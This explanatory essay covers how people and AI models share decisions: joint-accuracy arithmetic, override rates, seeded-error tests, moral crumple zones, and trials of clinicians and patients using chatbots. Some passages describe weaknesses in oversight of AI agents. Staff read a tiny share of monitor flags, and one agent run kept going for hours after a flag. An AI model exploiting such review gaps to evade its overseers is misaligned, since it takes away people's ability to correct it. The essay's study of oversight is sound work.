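# Decisions shared by people and AI models: testing them, and who carries the risk

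## How a person and a model share a decision, and how the result is measured

In many decisions about health, money and liberty, a computer model now produces a diagnosis, a score, a draft or an action, and a person accepts it, changes it or stops it. The models range from short statistical formulas to the large language models behind chatbots. Organisations keep a person in the process partly for accuracy, hoping that people will notice the model's mistakes, and partly for accountability, since a court can hold a doctor responsible but not software. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which draws on several disciplines, reports mixed evidence that this works. It also notes that organisations often adopt these systems because they expect better decisions than human experts make, yet then ask human experts to find the systems' mistakes.

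The combined system is the model, the person, the interface between them and the working rules that together produce one decision. Testing the model or the person alone cannot show whether this system works well, so the test has to cover all of it. The reviewer is the person who sees the model's output and can accept, change or reject it before or while it takes effect.

### Four ways of sharing a decision

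In the loosest arrangement, the model advises a person who makes the decision and could have made it without the model. For example, a route planner suggests a road, and the driver, who may know about school-run traffic, takes it or chooses another.

A model can also sort cases between itself and people. A spam filter, for example, handles most junk mail itself and leaves the rest in the inbox for its owner to judge. The reviewer sees only some of the cases, and the model's mistakes in the others go unnoticed unless someone checks the junk folder. The share that people review can be very small. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic, where automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week and staff read about 50 of them.

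Under an approval rule, nothing the model proposes takes effect until a person approves it. For example, an email program drafts a reply and the user presses send. How much control the user has depends on whether they read the draft, even though an approval rule looks like the strictest form of control.

Finally, the model may act by itself while a person supervises and steps in when something goes wrong, as a driver does when the car holds its own lane and speed. Timing matters here in a way it does not elsewhere, because the output is already having effects while the supervisor is deciding what to do. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

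Engineers and lawyers often describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop" (taking part in each decision), "on the loop" (supervising) or "out of the loop". In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) find these labels too coarse and classify set-ups by whether a person's answer can alter what the machine computes. If a route planner shows one route and the driver can only accept or reject it, they call that trivial monitoring, the weakest kind of control. By this standard, a bare approve-or-reject button is also trivial monitoring, however important the decision. If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, the person acts at the endpoint. If it asks about departure time, passengers and luggage, and recalculates the route after each answer, they call that involved interaction.

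Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to spot trouble before the final output. They also note that the more often human answers steer the computation, the harder it becomes to predict the outcome or explain it later. Their argument, which comes from the theory of computation, establishes how much influence a person could have, but not how many errors a tired person will catch.

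### Four things that "responsibility" can mean

Saying that the reviewer "is responsible" for a decision can mean any of four things. It can refer to the task of catching the model's errors, the authority to change the outcome, legal liability (the duty to pay damages or face a penalty when harm follows), or public blame from newspapers, colleagues and the injured party's family, whatever a court later decides. The four may fall on different parties, including the reviewer, the provider (the organisation that builds the system) and the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use), or on no one.

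Task and authority are the easiest to separate, because an employer can assign someone to check a system without giving them the means to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses an account in which an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A stop button provides only the causal power, so someone who is allowed to press it but cannot tell when to do so has authority only in a limited sense.

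*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a ration shop in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. When the system failed, food was denied, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility.

A reviewer with knowledge and authority may still fail to use them. The best-known reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. A nurse who would have questioned a dose on a handwritten chart may accept the same dose on a screen. Because this bias is predictable, a deployer who asks someone to catch errors under conditions in which people are known to miss them is partly responsible for the errors that person misses.

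In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can bear moral and legal responsibility for a failure he had little control over, and that this protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a collision to protect the driver.

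One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, the substitute reading was wrong, and for weeks managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with a pipe that kept clogging. Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and control passed abruptly to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. They mishandled a stall that should have been simple to recover from. American news coverage led with the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors,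 but not yet on this aircraft.

As Elish describes them, the legal and technical rules of flying also tend to put the blame on the pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so an accident that arises in the handover itself can only be counted as the pilot's failure.

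She does not claim that this always happens. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s whose software error led technicians to deliver massive overdoses. The blame and the lawsuits went to the manufacturer. The technicians could have learned of the error only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already decided that the technicians were not at fault. A few chosen accidents can show that a moral crumple zone exists and suggest when to expect one (after a sudden, heavily reported event, with an operator who was visibly at the controls), but they cannot show how often it occurs. She studies public blame, mainly in the United States, and sets legal liability aside, though she argues that blame may influence accident reports and, through them, the law.

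### Joint accuracy

Whether the reviewer deserves blame depends in part on what any reviewer could have achieved, and for a yes/no decision some short arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let *a* be the retention rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer leaves in place, and *c* the correction rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right. Joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right after both have acted, is then

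joint accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*c*

The left-hand term counts correct outputs that the reviewer keeps, and the right-hand term counts errors that she fixes. Without a reviewer, accuracy would be *p*. Review therefore improves accuracy only if (1 − *p*)·*c* exceeds *p*·(1 − *a*), meaning that she fixes more errors than she introduces.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.90), and a reviewer keeps 97% of its right answers (*a* = 0.97) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (*c* = 0.30). In 1,000 cases, the model gets 900 right, and the reviewer wrongly changes 27 of them. She corrects 30 of the 100 it gets wrong. Joint accuracy is 0.903, so checking all 1,000 cases yields a net gain of three correct answers.

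Now the provider ships a better model, with *p* = 0.95. The reviewer meets errors half as often and grows less watchful, so *c* falls to 0.10. Out of 1,000 cases, she repairs five of the 50 wrong outputs and still wrongly changes 3% of the right ones, or 28.5. Joint accuracy is 0.9265, which is higher than before but lower than the 0.95 the model would have reached alone. Review now lowers accuracy, and a manager who tracked only joint accuracy would miss this. To break even, the reviewer would need a correction rate of 0.57, up from 0.27 with the old model. If a model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly changes 3% of its right outputs lowers accuracy even if she corrects every error.

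The figures are illustrative, but experiments support the drop in vigilance. Psychologists have long found that people searching for a visual target miss it more often as it becomes rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too. If the effect extends to errors in a model's output, which is plausible but not proven, improving the model will by itself make its reviewer miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

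Where the model advises a person who has a view of her own, *a* and *c* break down further. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a formula with the person's unaided accuracy, call it *h*, and two rates for cases in which she and the model disagree: how often she takes advice that is right, and how often she takes advice that is wrong. If the person and the model err independently, and nobody changes her mind when the two agree, then

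*a* = *h* + (1 − *h*) × (rate of taking right advice)

*c* = *h* × (1 − rate of taking wrong advice)

They applied this to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. The model was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people, they took its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. So these people were more stubborn than gullible. This is compatible with automation bias, because the figures concern people who already held a contrary opinion, whereas someone who sees the model's answer before forming a view has no earlier opinion to hold on to.

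Rough arithmetic on those averages gives a retention rate of about 0.82, a correction rate of about 0.45 and joint accuracy near 0.74. People alone would have reached about 0.69. Researchers call the result augmentation when the person and model together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they do better than either alone. The pooled averages show augmentation but no synergy, though they combine very different tasks, and in some of those tasks advised people did beat the model.

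*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking cases in which a court may rule against a party that has not responded to a claim. Unaided people did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement. People working with the assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they did better than the assistant alone on most requirements.

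The formula gives all errors equal weight. A missed cancer and a needless biopsy each count as one wrong decision, so in medicine it makes sense to calculate *p*, *a* and *c* separately for patients with and without the disease. When a decision has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong output with another, which counts as a change but not as a correction.

### Why the override rate says little

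Organisations seldom know *a* and *c*. Their software can easily record the override rate, which is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly. For a yes/no decision, this rate equals *p*·(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)·*c*, the share of decisions the reviewer spoils plus the share the reviewer rescues. The important information is the size of each share, which the total does not show.

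| Model accuracy *p* | Retention *a* | Correction *c* | Override rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 5.7% | 0.903 |
| 0.90 | about 0.937 | 0 | 5.7% | 0.843 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 5.7% | 0.957 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 3.35% | 0.9265 |

The top three rows have the same model and the same override rate, so a supervisor who saw only the log could not tell the reviewers apart. Yet one reviewer barely improves on the model, another only makes the results worse, and the third corrects more than half of the wrong outputs and never overrides a right one.

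A low override rate is no easier to interpret. It may mean that the model is good, or that the reviewer accepts its output without checking it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that in experiments, when a person's initial decision already matches the advice, nobody can infer whether she relied on the advice or merely agreed with it. To find out, one has to record her judgment before she sees the output, which most workplaces would regard as duplicate work. High joint accuracy can also mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. A reviewer who accepts everything from an accurate model achieves high joint accuracy without showing this ability. In the terms used here, she has *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, so joint accuracy equals *p*.

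### Why testing is costly, and how seeded cases help

To measure *c*, testers need cases in which the model is wrong and they know the right answer, and a good model produces few of them. If the model errs 1% of the time, 10,000 cases with known answers will yield about 100 errors. If the reviewer catches 30 of those, the estimated correction rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be as low as 21% or as high as 39%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 errors, and so 90,000 cases, each with a right answer established by an expert panel, a laboratory or later events. The same 10,000 cases would give the retention rate to within a fraction of a point, so testers need far fewer cases to measure how often reviewers spoil good outputs than to measure how often they correct the errors that review is meant to catch.

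Seeded cases avoid this problem. The tester places a case with a known error in the reviewer's ordinary queue and records whether she catches it. A hundred seeded errors replace 10,000 ordinary cases. Pistillo and colleagues note that American regulators already require similar tests in two settings. At airport checkpoints, the system projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory does not. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same kind of test for people who review AI agents' work inside the companies that develop the agents. Testers have seeded flaws to see what the automated monitors miss, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

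Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million seeded images and 728 screeners. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences in skill and the rest was chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that the average detection rate was below 90%. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the formula that Buser and colleagues use, this would take roughly 170 and 390 images per screener, respectively. The scores also predicted who would catch real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests, which is the best reason to believe that seeded cases measure real detection skill.

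One weakness of planted test cases is that some look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of projected images. Buser and colleagues later reported that the screeners found artefacts in about a third of them. Another weakness is that reviewers who suspect a test may try harder.

Seeding errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. Adding 50 displays that contained a T, with feedback after each, raised detection in the ordinary displays as well. When the students had to look for either of two letters, detection improved mostly for the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that the students improved because they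 looked sooner at shapes like the seeded one, not because they inspected more items. This partly helps an organisation that wants to catch errors, since seeding works as training. But a reviewer will probably catch more errors with seeded cases in her queue than without them, so her score would overstate her usual performance. The score may also be a poor guide to how well she catches kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.

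### What moves the two rates

The interface changes both *a* and *c*, so neither is a fixed trait of a person. In an experiment on checking whether sentences were factually correct, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters tended to over-rely on the model's overall judgment when the screen also showed the model's evidence and reasoning, or its confidence. Added explanation could make people more compliant, the opposite of what many designers would expect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on 122 questions where the model had low confidence, one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and produced no significant gain where it was wrong. The paper treats this asymmetry as over-reliance, though where the model was wrong, people did not do measurably worse with the assistance than without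 it. Splitting the questions into subtasks, so that people never saw the model's answer, did not produce the same asymmetry.

The order of work matters as much as what the screen shows. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and the model judge each case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The procedure scored about 10 points higher than advice when the model was right. It scored about 12 points lower when the model was wrong, because people tend to find the same cases hard as the model does. Since the model was usually right, the procedure scored 4.45 points higher overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The comparison recombined judgments from existing datasets, so it doesn't show how the procedure would perform in a working clinic.

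Reviewers also differ in how often they accept a model's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on judgments about tutoring. Expertise helped, but when the model supplied only a label and the label was wrong, the tutors still went wrong 66% of the time, compared with about 76% for the online participants. Testing whoever is available online may therefore give a misleading error rate for the staff who will do the job. In this case, the estimate would have been too high.

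Workload directly affects how well an overseer detects problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer has to pick out signs of trouble from other information on the screen, and lists too little viewing time and lapses of attention among the obstacles. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that raises 5,000 flags for a team that handles 50 a week, which would create a backlog of about two years. They accept that people could work faster in an emergency, but that would leave less time for each case and probably lower *c*.

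The provider may also update the model several times a year. A new version changes *p* and may change the kinds of mistake the model makes. If reviewers learn to look for errors they have met before, as the students with their letters did, some of that skill will not carry over. A deployer who accepts an update has to measure the correction rate again, using newly seeded errors of the kinds the new version makes, even if the staff and the screen have not changed.

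## Doctors and patients who consult a chatbot

Chatbots built on large language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that one in six American adults consults one about their health at least once a month. Exam questions come with the relevant facts already picked out, but a doctor or patient who consults a chatbot has to pick out the facts, write the question and then judge the reply. Two randomised trials, one with physicians and one with members of the public, measured the gap between what models achieved alone and what people achieved using them. The models in both trials are now old, so the exact scores are out of date, but a later trial with a newer model found the same kind of gap.

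### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the end of 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six diagnostic cases. About half were fully trained and half were residents, and most worked in internal medicine. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus in addition to their usual sources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. The others had only their usual sources. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

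For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders gave points for every part without knowing which group the physician was in. The score therefore measures the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, so it isn't a measure of joint accuracy.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers ran GPT-4 alone on the same cases three times, its median score was 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians working without it, but with so few runs the confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 30. All 22 physicians whose transcripts were available had used the chatbot, so reluctance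 to open it does not explain the result.

Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain part of the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas the physicians had no training in prompting the model. The trial did not test this explanation. The comparison also favours GPT-4, because clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the findings. In a consulting room, someone would have to do that work before the model could score anything like 92%. Goh and colleagues warn against using the figure to argue for diagnosis without a doctor.

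### Later trials, including some that found a benefit

GPT-4 helped more with deciding what to do for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that they scored 6.5 points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two more minutes per case.

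*From Tool to Teammate* took up the puzzle that Goh and colleagues had left by changing how physicians and the model work together. It used a custom version of GPT-4 with instructions to collaborate on the diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% and 82% in two versions of this workflow and 75% with conventional resources, while the model alone scored 90%.

The largest gain came from Pakistan. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that in a randomised trial of 58 physicians there, those with GPT-4o scored 71% and those without it scored 43%. According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), all participants were to have at least ten hours of training in using the model and checking its output. Because both groups had the training, measuring its effect would have required a third group that used the model without it. *Impact of LLM Assistance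 on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found a significant improvement with GPT-4o.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a newer model though no longer the newest. The 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases. Physicians in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three. Accuracy was 37.2% without GPT-5, 57.5% with it, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone, so the advice closed about half the gap between the physicians and the model.

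| Trial | Model | Physicians without it | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Custom GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different cases, scoring and control groups, so only the figures within a row are comparable. Goh and colleagues let their control group search the internet, while the kidney specialists without GPT-5 had no competing resource, which probably made GPT-5 look more helpful.

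The kidney specialists committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so the trial also shows where the rest of the gap came from. In 178 cases the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the physicians corrected 85 of these, or 48%. That is higher than the 34% in the datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues pooled, but more than half of the useful advice still had no effect.

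Bentegeac and colleagues also report that one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The chance that wrong advice misleads a physician is probably higher than one in 69, because the 69 appear to be all the correct first answers in the AI group (25.4% of roughly 270), including those where GPT-5 gave the same answer as the physician and so could not have misled them. Experiments that use deliberately wrong advice measure this chance more directly.

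All of these trials used written cases. In Nairobi, the clinic network Penda Health and OpenAI studied a tool called AI Consult during 39,849 real visits at 15 clinics. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support (2025)*, clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, as judged by independent physicians. AI Consult checks the clinician's work during the visit and appears only when it detects a possible mistake, so clinicians don't have to think of a question to ask, which may partly explain why it helped. But OpenAI supplied the model and its staff co-wrote the study, and a drop in physician-rated errors does not establish that patients recovered better.

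### Members of the public

A patient who consults a chatbot at home reviews its advice herself, and she is also the person who suffers if she misses an error. She is free to ignore the advice but usually lacks the knowledge to tell when she should.

Bean and colleagues tested this arrangement in the autumn of 2024 with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. Participants imagined themselves as the patient and said which service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

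The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. People in the control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, who had only what they could find for themselves, did significantly better than the chatbot users. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of at most about 48%.

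The gap between the models alone and their users was smaller for choosing a service. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models contributed to the errors, since even a user who copied their answers exactly would have been wrong in over 40% of cases. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer versions. The best model was right 78% of the time, on an easier scale with three options.

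### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to identify two stages at which relevant conditions were lost. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of answers when they had the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants (about 69% overall). The larger loss came next, when many participants left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. Fewer than 35% of participants' answers included a relevant condition.

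The loss before that point occurred because users often left out information the model needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors take a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late (2026)* uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients volunteer and what a model needs. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history alone led to the eventual diagnosis in 66 of them.

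The models made the correct suggestions that users dropped hard to recognise. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's list at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Some users steered the conversation away from a mistake, so lay people can occasionally catch a model's errors.

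One remedy for missing information is to make the chatbot ask for it. *Towards Better Health Conversations (2025)* describes a prototype that had to ask between four and ten clarifying questions before it answered. Participants discussed their own health questions, which made the conversations more realistic but left researchers without agreed right answers to score against. More questions could fix only the missing information, and users would still have to choose among the conditions the model suggests.

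The participants in Bean and colleagues' trial were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might panic and describe them worse. The scenarios also concerned common conditions, which ordinary web pages cover well. For rare diseases, a chatbot might have a bigger advantage over a search engine.

### Exams and simulated patients as substitutes for people

Testing 1,298 people is expensive, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts the same result. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first used 236 questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam benchmark, about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were almost unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered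 the matching scenario correctly.

The other test replaced the participants with simulated patients. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it talk to each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. Their choices of service also varied too little, and were either all right or all wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

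The simulation was too optimistic, and it was not even useful for showing which scenarios people would find hard. If the simulated scores had tracked the human ones exactly, the regression slope between them would have been 1. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship. For choosing a service, they were between 0.20 and 0.33, with wide margins of error. Another simulator might do better, since these results come from one prompt and one model, but its designers would have to check it against real people before anyone could rely on it.

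Tests without human users remain common. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated it on written cases. Such a test can expose dangerous advice, but OpenAI could not infer from a good score how many patients will describe their symptoms fully or act on the advice.

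### How general the gap is

Medicine may be unusual, so it helps to look at a wider range of tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, a model alone and the two together. The tasks included classifying images, spotting fake reviews and writing text. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the model.

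To compare experiments that used different scales, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so on average there was no synergy. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 2.3 points below the better of the two working alone.

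The combination did, however, score higher than people alone, a result called augmentation. The difference was a *g* of 0.64, or 6.4 points on the same imaginary test. The two results are compatible because the model was often much better than the person. In those cases, its advice improves the person's decisions, but the person's remaining mistakes keep the pair's score below the model's.

Two of the experiments used the same interface and a model that was right 73% of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the model 69%, still below the model alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the model 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. The pooled results fit this explanation, since the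 combination beat both when people were better than the model (*g* = 0.46) and fell short of the model when the model was better (*g* = −0.54). If that pattern still holds, then as models improve, the combination will do worse than the model alone on more tasks.

Whether a lack of synergy matters depends on the alternative to having the doctor and the model work together. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, it is useful to compare the pair with the doctor alone, and augmentation is a real gain. If the model could make the diagnosis by itself, a pair that does worse than the model needs another justification, such as accountability.

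The effect also differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose among fixed options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes the confidence interval included zero. Creation therefore looks more promising than decision-making, though a gain remains unproven. Showing people the model's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

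These averages don't reliably predict how any particular system will perform, because almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the model's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the model in advance the parts of the work each did best, which is too few to judge whether that works better.

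### Feedback and repeated use

Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

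Feedback seemed to matter most when the model also explained its output. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did clearly worse than the better party (*g* = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), though its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. This could be why explanations had no benefit on average, since people who never learn the right answer can't tell a sound explanation from a plausible one. But the positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes, and no study randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that made synergy more likely.

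Doctors often get feedback late or not at all. A doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never learn of the mistake if the patient goes to another clinic. She might therefore learn less about a model's weaknesses from years of working with it than from an afternoon in a laboratory where she sees the right answer after every case.

Trials seldom follow users for long enough to show how experience with an algorithm changes them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, and found that only 51 addressed such changes. They propose randomising when each doctor gains and loses access to a tool. Researchers could then compare new and experienced users on the same day to see whether habit makes people more or less careful.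 They could also test whether using the tool had improved or weakened doctors' own skills, by comparing those who had just lost it with those who had never had it.

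## Nurses and physicians working with a tool that is sometimes wrong

The trial with kidney specialists showed little about how often wrong advice misleads physicians. A hospital needs to know this before it relies on its staff to catch a tool's mistakes. To measure it, researchers pick cases in which they know a tool fails, or add errors to its output.

### Joint Activity Testing

An average over all cases mixes cases where a tool helps with cases where it misleads. Joint Activity Testing, which its developers have used since 2020, separates them. Testers assemble cases in which the tool does well, others in which it does poorly and a few in which it does very badly. The same people judge cases with and without the tool. The testers then compare assisted and unassisted judgments at each level of tool performance to show how well people perform as the tool gets worse.

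The developers describe their largest test in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Two of its authors, Mike Rayo and Dane Morey, work at Ohio State University, and Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) gives the date of the full paper in *npj Digital Medicine* as June 2025. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. An early-warning tool came in four displays:

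- no assistance
- a percentage that predicted how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- the patient's vital signs, with annotations that highlighted the relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant giving high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest. Compared with working without the tool, participants did 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

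These percentages express the change in concern as a share of the gap between participants' ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients when they had no tool. They don't count errors or deaths. Suppose unaided nurses rate emergencies at 7 on average and other patients at 3, a gap of 4 points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency patient by 4 points, their judgment is 100% worse, and they rate that patient the same as an average non-emergency patient. At 120% worse, the rating drops by 4.8 points to 2.2, below the non-emergency average.

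An average gain can hide the cases where a tool makes judgment worse. In an invented example, a tool improves judgment by 60% in 95 cases out of 100 and worsens it by 110% in the other five. The average is a gain of 51.5%, and it would stay positive until about 35 cases in 100 were misleading. A hospital might still want such a tool, but it can't decide from the average, because a missed emergency usually does far more harm than a needless check on a stable patient.

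Assessed separately, the nurses and the tool seemed to have complementary strengths, since the tool performed poorly on cases that nurses found easy. But misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge these easy cases too. Adding annotations to the prediction, which might have helped nurses check it, made no significant difference. Annotations alone shifted judgments in the same directions as predictions did, but by less. Further analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. AI Frontiers argues that the tool changed how they thought about the patient rather than how hard they tried.

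Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects against this. With only ten cases, the figures for the best and worst predictions may also depend on a handful of patients. The developers concede that the method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. They also warn against only patching the failures a test finds, because no test finds them all and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather use the results to help staff recognise and recover from unforeseen errors.

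### A tool that gets worse while people use it

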